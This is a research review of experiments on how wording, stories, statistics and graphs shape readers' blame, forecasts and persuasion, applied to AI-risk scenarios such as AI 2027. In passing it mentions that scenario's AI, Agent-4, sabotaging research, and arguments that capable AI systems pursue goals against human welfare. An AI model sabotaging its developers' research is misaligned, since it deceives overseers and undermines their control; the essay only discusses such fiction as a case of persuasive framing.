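Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave each of 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In both, Mrs Smith gets up from her table, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. In the agentive account, she flops the napkin onto the candle, topples the candle and overturns the table. In the other, the napkin flops, the candle topples and the table overturns. Mrs Smith appears throughout both accounts, so every reader could see that her movements started the fire.

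Students who read the agentive account blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Each difference is about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen student who had read the agentive account would blame her more than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 65% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average payment they demanded rose with the rating, from $426 to $615 to $974. Wording still made a difference of $153, but the panel's explicit rating had a larger effect, with a gap of $548 between the lowest and highest ratings.

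The third experiment used a real event. At the 2004 Super Bowl, the singer Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. Fausey and Boroditsky had 589 people read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and about two-thirds of them also watched the video. Participants then divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance.

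| Wording | Timberlake | Jackson | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentive | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Non-agentive | 30% | 27% | 43% |

After non-agentive wording, participants blamed Timberlake less and chance more, by almost the same amount. The average fine they proposed for him was also lower, at about $58,000 instead of $89,000. Watching the video did not remove the effect. Wording did not affect the fines for Jackson or the broadcaster CBS, whose actions the two texts described identically.

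This result suggests a danger for impersonal scenarios, since readers who see no doer may conclude that the outcome was bad luck. But chance was the only option in the experiment that was not a person, so participants could not blame the design of the costume or the pressure to put on a memorable show. Given the option, readers of an impersonal scenario might blame competition rather than chance, and they would then understand the Production Web better than if they blamed one manager.

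The experiment cannot show whether the readers who blamed Mrs Smith more also judged her more accurately, because there is no correct payment to compare their answers with. Agentive wording may have drawn attention to what she did, or it may have suggested a carelessness that neither account mentions.

Outside the laboratory, Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of nearly 200,000 trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77% of the cases whose records contained "burned it" and in 57% of those with "it burned". The wording may have influenced juries, or witnesses may have said "burned it" more often when the defendant was guilty.

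### The effect in another language

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments after publicly registering their plans. They replicated the original results among English-speaking Americans, with effects in the first experiment of 0.58 standard deviations for blame and 0.47 for payment, close to the original figures. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the effect on blame was only 0.18, and there was no effect on payment in either experiment.

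These effect sizes come from *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a University of Zagreb master's thesis that tested whether the effect extends to other accidents. Posavec wrote 13 new stories in Croatian, and 462 people aged 18 to 30 read all of them, with the version of each story chosen at random. Agentive wording raised blame in four stories, but only one of those results remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Wording did not affect punishment in any story. The simple average of the 13 effects on blame is about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a ninth of the original effect.

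The story that passed the strict test is about a man who loses control of a drone and injures a cyclist. In the non-agentive version, the drone heads straight for the cyclist and crashes into his bicycle. With this wording, average blame for the man fell from 5.40 to 4.83. Posavec points out that this was the only story in which another moving thing could replace the man as the doer. Impersonal scenarios often replace the doer too, as when "the market demanded automation" puts the market where a manager might have been. However, one story out of 13 is weak evidence, and Posavec thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

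The difference between the languages may come from habit. English speakers usually name the doer even when describing an accident, so "the candle toppled" may sound to them like a hint that nobody was at fault. Spanish and Japanese speakers leave the doer out more often. Posavec suspected that Croatian is similar, but had no data on how Croatian speakers normally describe accidents.

Posavec's methods could also have weakened the effect. The participants were unpaid, nearly 40% of those who opened the survey did not finish it, and some invitations said it was about blame. Reading 13 similar stories may also have led people to answer more deliberately, but that cannot explain the result for the story everyone read first, about a freezer. The freezer story had six altered verbs, as many as the restaurant fire story, yet blame was slightly lower in the agentive version.

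### Markets that climb

Wording can affect what readers expect as well as whom they blame. Commentators often write about share prices as if they had intentions. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, distinguish agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", from object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq was pushed higher". They predicted that agent metaphors would strengthen continuance bias, the tendency to expect a trend to continue, because people assume that a climbing creature wants to get higher.

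Students at Cornell University saw six days of prices for the Nasdaq, an American share index, with a sentence of commentary on each day. The index rose on three days and fell on three. Some students saw each day's prices as a chart and others saw them as a table. The students rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The continuance score is the average rating after rising days minus the average after falling days, so zero means the day's direction made no difference.

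| Format | Agent metaphor | Object metaphor | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 1.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Table of numbers | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

With a chart, students who read agent metaphors expected trends to continue significantly more than the others did, but the difference was not significant with a table. A direct test of whether the format changed the effect on students' own forecasts was also not significant, so these results don't show that tables protect readers.

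That test matters because the effect has two possible explanations. Students may have pictured the index as a creature with a goal, or they may have taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator was confident. Morris and colleagues also asked students what the commentator expected, and found that the wording affected students' own forecasts through their answers. They still prefer the first explanation, because they argue that a hint from the commentator would work equally well beside a table. Since the evidence on format is weak, the second explanation remains plausible. It also fits AI scenarios, whose readers usually know that the writer thinks the trend will continue.

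The size of the experiment is unclear. The 2006 manuscript gives 64 participants, but the statistics it reports imply 108.

Such metaphors are common. In 1,454 descriptions of share indices on a CNBC business programme in the first half of 2000, Morris and colleagues counted 569 agent metaphors, 433 object metaphors and 452 plain descriptions. Agent metaphors were more frequent when prices rose, and object metaphors when they fell. The same pattern appeared when 70 Stanford students described charts aloud, even when the chart supposedly showed an index of energy shortages, where a rise was bad news.

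An AI scenario usually includes some quantities that rise and others that fall. A writer might say that AI revenue "climbed" while labour's share of income "slid", without meaning anything by the choice of verbs. If the Cornell result applies, readers would expect the growth in revenue to last longer than the fall in labour's share, even if both had the same cause.

Expecting a trend to continue is a mistake with daily share prices, because one day's movement barely helps predict the next. It can be reasonable when the trend has a lasting cause. In the earlier translation example, a reader who expected the ratio of AI work to human work to keep doubling would have been right. Continuance bias in an AI scenario is therefore only the part of the expectation that goes beyond the evidence, and an experiment could measure it only if the correct forecast were known.

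Explanations can have a similar effect to metaphors. Morris and colleagues describe a trading game from 1987 in which some players received news that seemed to explain each day's prices. Those players bought after prices rose, sold after prices fell and did worse than players without the news. Impersonal scenarios explain nearly every movement they report, so even one written entirely in plain verbs might encourage readers to extend its trends too far.

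Some agent metaphors may have the opposite effect. "The Nasdaq finally reached its 3000 target" suggests that the index has met its goal and may now rest. The investor Benjamin Graham described the market as "Mr. Market", a salesman whose mood changes daily, to persuade readers that prices would not keep moving in one direction. Morris and colleagues discuss both examples but did not test them.

The students also made forecasts but did not trade, so the research did not measure investment decisions. *When talking stocks mind your metaphors* (Chazen Global Insights, 2007), a Columbia Business School article about the research, nevertheless warned that listening too closely to commentary could harm investors' portfolios. *Metaphor, Media, and the Market* (Williams, 2013) did find that metaphors in financial news affected people's later investment decisions.

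### When the doer is an AI system

A sentence about AI can present the system, its maker or its user as the doer. *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 aims and plans, whereas an impersonal scenario might describe companies using AI to automate research. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), by researchers at the University of South Carolina, compares similar wordings.

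The story is about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice on treating a cold puts several people in hospital and kills one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company's role is more prominent, and the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students in the final sample rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
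|---|---|---|
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, but readers disagreed widely. The most common ratings for Dr. A.I. were 0, 50 and 100, so some readers thought an AI system could not be responsible at all and others held it fully responsible.

The researchers found effects only in statistical models that accounted for how much experience with AI people reported. Less experienced students held Dr. A.I. more responsible when the story presented it as an agent, as the researchers had predicted, but more experienced students did not. This fits the idea that people rely on the wording when they don't clearly understand how a system works.

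The result for the company is harder to interpret. The researchers report that presenting the AI as an agent reduced the company's responsibility, which would matter a great deal in court. Yet the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version. Both findings can be correct, because the statistical model allows the effect of wording to vary with experience, and its estimate for wording applies at one level of experience. But the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample was small, the researchers selected the best-fitting of several models, and the evidence was only moderately strong.

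Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a much larger experiment with longer texts. Their 815 American participants each read seven or eight pages. Four of the five sets of texts explained either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, with or without language that attributes human qualities to AI. For example, one version says nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

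The texts on recommendation systems also differed in who did the influencing. In one version, the systems strongly influence what people buy, and in the other, companies use the systems to influence buyers. This comparison was a good test of whether naming companies makes readers hold them responsible.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes before and after the reading, including responsibility for harms, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. They used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI would equal human teachers. The data for language models alone gave weak evidence of an effect on that outcome. Naming companies did not detectably change how much responsibility readers assigned to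 developers and deployers.

The fifth set of texts, read by 97 people, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a much less positive view of AI's effect on society, so a single reading session can change opinions. They also had less confidence in safety testing, although Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after, which may explain part of the change. There was evidence that readers did not change how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers, or their overall views on the replacement of workers. The results on loss of human control were inconclusive. Content seems to matter more than wording, but even seven or eight pages about catastrophe clearly changed only two of the 13 outcomes.

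These findings are compatible with the restaurant experiments because the tasks differed. Fausey and Boroditsky's readers judged the event they had just read about, while Hou and colleagues' readers judged other cases, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Wording could affect whom readers blame in one scenario without affecting their general opinions about AI. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that small effects build up over months of exposure.

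### From a paragraph to a long scenario

Impersonal scenarios often leave out more than these texts did. Mrs Smith is missing from some clauses but appears elsewhere in the paragraph, so readers can easily work out what she did. Critch's sentence about countries that "end up loosening their regulatory stance" mentions no minister, so readers can't work out who made the decision. The effect on blame might be larger in that case, or readers might blame governments in general.

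The restaurant fire was also an accident, so "the table overturned" leaves out much less than "regulation loosened", which omits a choice, the alternatives to it and the reasons for rejecting them. The closest experiment to an institutional decision is one from 2016 that Posavec describes, in which a manager's mistake led to an unfair distribution of bonuses. Readers of the agentive account thought the manager's action more unfair and were more likely to say they would file a complaint. This effect on their stated willingness to act matters for scenarios meant to prompt a response, but the manager's action was also a mistake, not a deliberate policy.

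Readers' blame and expectations don't show whether they understood what happened. A student could make Mrs Smith pay the full $1,500 without remembering how the fire reached the carpet, or blame her for nothing and still know that moving the candle would have prevented the fire. None of these experiments tested whether an account is clear about causation, because none asked readers to explain the steps or to say what would have changed the outcome.

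Posavec describes a related result in which English speakers who had watched a series of events were better at remembering who was responsible for them if they read agentive phrases before the memory test. An impersonal scenario might therefore make it harder to remember who could have acted, even for readers who understood the causes while reading.

Hou and colleagues tested comprehension only to exclude careless readers. Participants had to answer at least seven of nine questions correctly. Of the 200 people who read about language models in human terms, 25 failed, compared with 38 of the 200 who read the version without those terms. If the two versions were equally easy to follow, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. For recommendation systems, the numbers of failures were almost equal, at 9 and 10.

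## Experiments on stories, statistics and graphs

The experiments on wording changed only a few verbs. Other researchers have compared different kinds of text, such as a story with an essay, or one person's experience with a statistic about many people. These comparisons are closer to the choice between an agent-centred plot and impersonal telling, but they don't match it exactly, because the texts differ in several ways at once.

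### What readers understand and remember

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of experiments from 37 articles. Participants read or heard either stories or expository texts, such as essays and textbook passages, and then answered questions or recalled what they could. On average, scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher for stories (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). This difference is about as large as the effect of wording on blame in the original restaurant fire experiment.

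The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension and 0.72 for memory, though the difference could be due to chance. The comprehension figure is more trustworthy because small experiments on memory tended to report larger effects, a sign that journals may have published too few unfavourable results. The comprehension experiments did not show this pattern clearly. About three-quarters of the 33,000 participants come from one article about a student reading test, but leaving out any single study barely changed the result.

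"Narrative" in this research normally implies characters. Mar and colleagues describe a plot in which a protagonist's goals conflict with other people's until the story reaches a climax and a resolution. *AI 2027* fits that description. Citrini's memo fits it only partly, since it has a time order and a chain of causes but no protagonist or climax. Mar and colleagues tested whether seven factors, including age and the type of test, influenced the effect, but the presence of characters was not one of them. Their result therefore favours character-centred plots over essays, but doesn't show how a story about markets would compare with either.

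The answer depends on why stories are easier. One reason Mar and colleagues give is that stories follow the order of time and cause, while essays often leave out connecting words such as "because". An impersonal scenario can follow that order and include those words. Another reason is that readers already know how people behave. They can infer that a character will be hurt if her friends don't invite her to their party. Few readers could infer that life insurers will have to raise money when regulators tighten the rules on their loans, so Citrini has to explain it.

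Readers may also have the wrong background knowledge. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts to explain a surge in inflation. The households gave less detailed explanations than the experts, often blamed politics, and focused more on supply than on demand. Consumer demand is a step in the loop in Citrini's memo, so many readers may need more help with that step than with the others.

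Remembering a scenario is also different from understanding its causes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a research survey by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), separates three tasks: learning which things affect which, estimating how strong each link is, and reasoning correctly from the links. A reader could remember every figure in a scenario and still fail at any of these tasks.

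A fair test would put the same facts into both kinds of text. Only eight of the studies in the meta-analysis tried to control the content. Their average advantage for stories was similar, at 0.57, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so the true effect could be zero. In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates about the circulatory system with either a story or an expository text. In the scores listed by Mar and colleagues, the story readers did slightly better on memory (34% against 30–31%) and slightly worse on comprehension (17% against 18–20%). The circulation of the blood, like the circulation of money, is a process without characters, and presenting it as a story made little difference.

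The relative influence of stories and statistics changes over time. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann asked people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. Participants got a statistic for one product, such as "4 of 13 selected reviews are positive", and a story for another. The story described a single review in detail, such as one by a diner called Justin who found the fish stale and the waiter rude. The final sample of 985 people made the same guesses again a day later. The table shows how far each type of information moved their guesses from the starting point of 50%.

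| | Effect at once | Effect after a day | Recalled correctly after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |

Recall counted as correct if participants remembered which type of information it was and whether it was good or bad. Only 7% could give the exact statistic. The statistic usually covered many reviews and the story only one, so the story was weaker evidence, but after a day it had more influence.

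Graeber and colleagues attribute this mainly to confusion between similar memories. The gap between stories and statistics grew when participants had to keep track of six products and shrank when there was only one. A trend dashboard, which consists of many similar figures, is therefore hard to remember. But stories that resembled one another also faded faster, so a large cast of similar executives could cause the same problem in an agent-centred plot.

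One remedy was to have some participants who saw a statistic also imagine a typical review behind it. Their first guesses were no different from those of participants who saw only the statistic, but a day later the statistic influenced them more. An impersonal scenario could likewise pair its most important statistic with a representative scene.

### Whom readers hold responsible

Citrini's story about the Salesforce product manager is what the political scientist Shanto Iyengar calls episodic framing, which presents an issue through a particular case or event. Most of Citrini's memo uses thematic framing, which presents the general conditions, such as the unemployment rate or a change in government policy. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic framing to a telephoto lens and thematic framing to a wide-angle lens.

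For the experiments in Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), people watched either thematic or episodic television news reports and then explained who or what was responsible for the problem. After thematic reports, according to a summary by Springer and Harwood, viewers pointed to failed government programmes, the political climate or economic conditions. After episodic reports about poor people, they were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their own poverty, though this depended on which poor person the report showed. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar concluded that television's reliance on single cases hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do.

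These results favour impersonal telling only over stories about people who suffer from a problem and have little power to solve it, like the poor person in an episodic report. The managers and officials who vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could have prevented the harm, so drawing attention to them doesn't hide who was responsible. The results are more of a warning to writers who illustrate an economic trend with one of its victims, because readers might blame the victim and decide, for example, that the product manager should have retrained sooner.

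*Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) linked an analysis of Dutch news about the economic crisis of 2009–2015 to a panel survey of 3,270 people. Those who had seen more episodic news held individual citizens less responsible for the crisis, the opposite of what Iyengar's work would suggest. The results for political responsibility were closer to Iyengar's. Episodic news reduced attributions of political responsibility and thematic news increased them, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

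An experiment in *Political news with a personal touch* (Boukes and colleagues, 2015) went against Iyengar's pattern more directly. Television news with a human-interest angle made viewers hold the government more responsible for the problem, which reduced their support for spending cuts. Viewers may treat one person's trouble as an example of a wider problem. Sympathy may matter too. *Who is responsible?* tested 80 participants, who gave their explanations a week after watching. Personalised news shifted those with high empathy further towards collective causes than those with low empathy.

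A single case can therefore lead people to blame the victim or the state, depending on the person shown and the audience. The evidence that accounts of general conditions lead readers to think about politics is a little more consistent. But an answer such as "economic conditions" doesn't identify anyone who could act. A thematic account has to say which conditions a government controls if it is to do so.

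### What persuades

Many scenario writers also want to change what people believe or do. Health communication researchers have often compared statistics with accounts of individual cases. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) combined such experiments in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. Their explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning, and intentions more on feeling.

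Across the 61 papers covered in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), anecdotes persuaded people more than statistics did when the subject was emotionally engaging, for example because it involved a severe threat, their health or themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject was not health, or the issue affected somebody else.

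Both meta-analyses suggest using a story to get people to act on a severe threat to themselves, and statistics to change their beliefs about a minor problem elsewhere. For changing beliefs about a severe threat, which is the usual case for a scenario about human extinction, Zebregs and colleagues' result favours statistics, while Freling and colleagues' favours an anecdote. The subject matter doesn't explain this conflict, since Zebregs and colleagues were concerned with health campaigns and Freling and colleagues count health among the engaging subjects.

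Environmental harm is another slow, collective danger, and Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that narratives about it increased both people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they were about the local area. A dashboard showing job losses in the reader's own region might therefore be more persuasive than one showing national totals.

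Most AI scenarios are long written texts, and print may be a poor medium for persuading people with stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of 0.063 between narrative and persuasion, which corresponds to about 0.4% of the variation in people's responses. Audio and video narratives had a significant effect, but printed ones did not.

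These studies mostly compare a case with a number, so they don't show whether a persuasive story needs an individual hero. *Visual policy narrative messaging improves COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (2023) comes closer to testing this. It reports an experiment from early 2021 with 3,900 people and four illustrated messages. The main character in three of them was the reader, the reader's circle or the reader's community, and the fourth had no narrative. The narratives encouraged vaccination indirectly, through people's feelings. The community fills a character's role here, as Ricoeur's quasi-characters do.

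In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's recommendation about each of several invented companies, sometimes with a paragraph praising or criticising the company. The paragraph had no plot and no named individual. Participants then learned that some of the recommendations were about a different company and therefore irrelevant. These recommendations still shifted their estimates by 1.3 percentage points when given alone, and by 4.2 points when given with praise or criticism. A neutral paragraph did not have this extra effect. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the paragraph had not influenced them.

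These shifts are small, but there should have been none. They suggest that evaluative detail about a person or an institution can leave an impression even after readers have good reason to ignore it. Readers of Citrini's memo and *AI 2027* know that the figures are invented, but the figures and scenes may still affect what they expect.

### How likely the outcome seems

Details can also make an outcome seem more probable than it is. Two events together can't be more likely than either alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

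In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The more specific forecast presumably seemed likelier because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension.

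Critics of such experiments have argued that people misunderstand the question. Someone who sees both options may take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". This misreading can't easily explain the analysts' answers, because each analyst saw only one of the two forecasts.

An agent-centred plot adds motives, which can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked people to rank several things he might have done by likelihood. People ranked "he killed an employee" higher when the option added "to prevent him from talking to the police". *AI 2027* may gain plausibility in the same way when it explains why Agent-4 sabotages research, although a system could do so for many other reasons.

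Adding a cause can also make an event seem more likely when the story is impersonal. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how likely a flood somewhere in North America was to drown more than 1,000 people, and the average estimate was 2.2%. For an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, the average was 3.1%, even though this version excluded floods with other causes or outside the earthquake's reach. Neither version mentions anyone having a goal or making a decision.

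Citrini's memo joins nine headlines into one causal story. If each development has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. A reader who considered each step separately would find it likely, and the explanations connecting the steps could make the whole story seem likely too.

High unemployment could also come about in other ways. If those added 10 percentage points to the scenario's 13%, the total chance of high unemployment would be 23%. A low probability for one detailed scenario is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the outcome it warns about. Because the two probabilities can differ, writers also have reason to state them separately.

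Both personal and impersonal accounts of the future can invite the conjunction fallacy, but a writer of impersonal ones can avoid it more easily. The forecast "Labour's share of income falls below 50% by 2035" could come true whichever companies automated first and whatever their managers wanted. A writer telling a story about particular people has to specify such details, and each one can only lower the probability that the whole account is right. Unfortunately, the lack of detail that makes the bare forecast more likely to come true may also make it less convincing to readers.

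The form of the question also affects people's answers. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher answer to the second question. When they were told that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Counting makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. A scenario writer could also use counts, by saying that of 100 possible futures, unemployment passes 10% in 23, and in 13 of those it does so by the route in the story.

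### Trends that readers underestimate

Impersonal accounts rely on trends more than stories with plots do, so readers who misjudge growth are more likely to misunderstand them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers. In one series, an index of pollution stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it would reach about 22,000. A person who kept adding the last yearly increase of 93 would expect 613.

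Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. People underestimated growth in both graphs and lists of numbers, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In the earlier translation example, AI does 91% of the work by year ten, but a reader who extended the first three years in a straight line would expect little more than 20%.

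This error can occur alongside the continuance bias that market metaphors seem to strengthen. A reader can be too sure that a trend will continue and still underestimate how far it will go. A scenario writer's task therefore includes convincing readers of how far a trend could go, as well as of its direction.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave psychologists a reason to study the problem again. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), by Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, reports three studies from March 2020, when cases in the United States were rising fast. Americans tended to think of the growth as linear. Those told to avoid this error gave higher estimates of the growth, and so were more willing to support social distancing. This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, perhaps because the instructions concerned one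 familiar process.

Writers can also change the graph's scale. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 900 to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. Steady doubling looks like an ever steeper curve on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

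In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear graph correctly answered a simple question comparing the deaths in two periods, against about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic graph. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions, and the scale affected how worried people were and which policies they preferred. However, in a Canadian experiment the same year, Semra Sevi and colleagues found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement.

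A later experiment supports using a logarithmic scale for a different purpose, predicting how a trend will continue. In *Analyzing the Misperception of Exponential Growth in Graphs* (2022), Lorenzo Ciccione, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and Stanislas Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered around the curve. The error was smaller when the graph used a logarithmic scale, when it showed a clean curve, and when participants knew more mathematics.

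The two results probably differ because the trends were different. Ciccione and colleagues' data were exponential, so on a logarithmic scale participants only had to continue a straight line. Deaths from Covid-19 stopped growing exponentially because people changed their behaviour and governments imposed restrictions. A logarithmic graph also makes amounts hard to compare, since a large increase late in the series can look smaller than a small one at the start.

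An AI scenario needs to show both amounts and growth rates. A linear graph of the number of robots shows how many people they could replace, and a logarithmic graph shows whether their growth rate is rising or falling. Stating the doubling time and the final figure in words would help readers who can't interpret the logarithmic graph. Neither graph shows whether the trend will last, which depends on causes such as the supply of metal or a change in the law.

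A story told through characters can show growth through its effect on daily life, as *AI 2027* does when OpenBrain's researchers wake to another week's progress. Readers don't have to extend a curve to understand that people can no longer keep up. An impersonal account can do the same without characters, for instance by saying that the industry now changes as much between two meetings of parliament as it once did between two elections.

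## How the public and the markets responded to AI futures of both kinds

Most of the experiments on stories and statistics were about subjects other than AI, such as product reviews or Covid-19. A few polls and focus groups have tested arguments about AI, and in February 2026 investors and economists reacted publicly to Citrini's memo.

### Eleven arguments and 500 people

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports an informal poll of about 500 Americans, who estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After the arguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it, and the average rose by about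 1.3 percentage points.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Strongest | People who gain much more power may choose outcomes that others find catastrophic; AI speeds up the spread of dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to make real choices |
| Middle | AI is like a second, superior species; capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare; AI makes better decisions than people, so people hand most decisions over |
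| Weakest | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; AI intensifies harmful competition; AI will have large effects, which bring large risks; experts think a catastrophe is possible; AI will contribute to music (the control) |

AI Impacts describes the strongest arguments as being about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the middle group as being about bad new agents. However, the ranking doesn't consistently favour impersonal accounts. The first argument in the table is about powerful people and what they want. The argument about handing over decisions, which is closest to gradual disempowerment, is in the middle group. The one about competition, which is closest to Critch's Production Web, is near the bottom.

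The arguments also differ in much more than who acts. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the species argument concludes that AI will dominate humans, while the competition argument stops at the claim that AI will make competition more intense, so readers have to work out the catastrophe themselves.

Only about 45 people read each argument. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change for one argument would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the average rise. The overall result is also uncertain, because if people who changed their estimates were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 6% of the time.

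The control argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. It did poorly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Their ratings must therefore reflect something besides the strength of the case for danger.

Small changes in the method also had large effects. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, so someone who had started at 24% might reasonably have lowered their estimate. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and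 scrappy" and did not analyse it carefully.

The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers cannot show which one respondents feared. In an October 2025 study of public concerns, Clearer Thinking listed "ceding of more and more control to AIs" separately from superintelligence and concentration of power.

### Tests of campaign messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to demand AI regulation, so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

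They suggest that the result was poor because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. They think *AI 2027* is weakened by the second of these, because the story feels unrealistic to readers with no intuition for exponential growth. They don't report testing a version that shows the growth through daily life.

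Their test compared messages by subject, so the result doesn't show that impersonal telling works better. Many impersonal scenarios are about jobs, and *AI 2027* is about a hostile machine, but either subject can be told either way. A message about jobs can describe one dismissed accountant or the national unemployment rate, and Critch's impersonal story ends in extinction.

An impersonal forecast about jobs had little effect in a March 2024 survey described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Participants read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Three groups each read a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth read no date. Even the early dates did not make people worry about losing their jobs, and the political scientist Anil Menon called beliefs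 about automation "stubborn". However, the text did not include a chain of causes like the one in Citrini's memo, so the survey tested a bare forecast more than an impersonal story.

The research firm Engagious tried a story about an actual AI system in dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script supported its warnings of catastrophe by quoting Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

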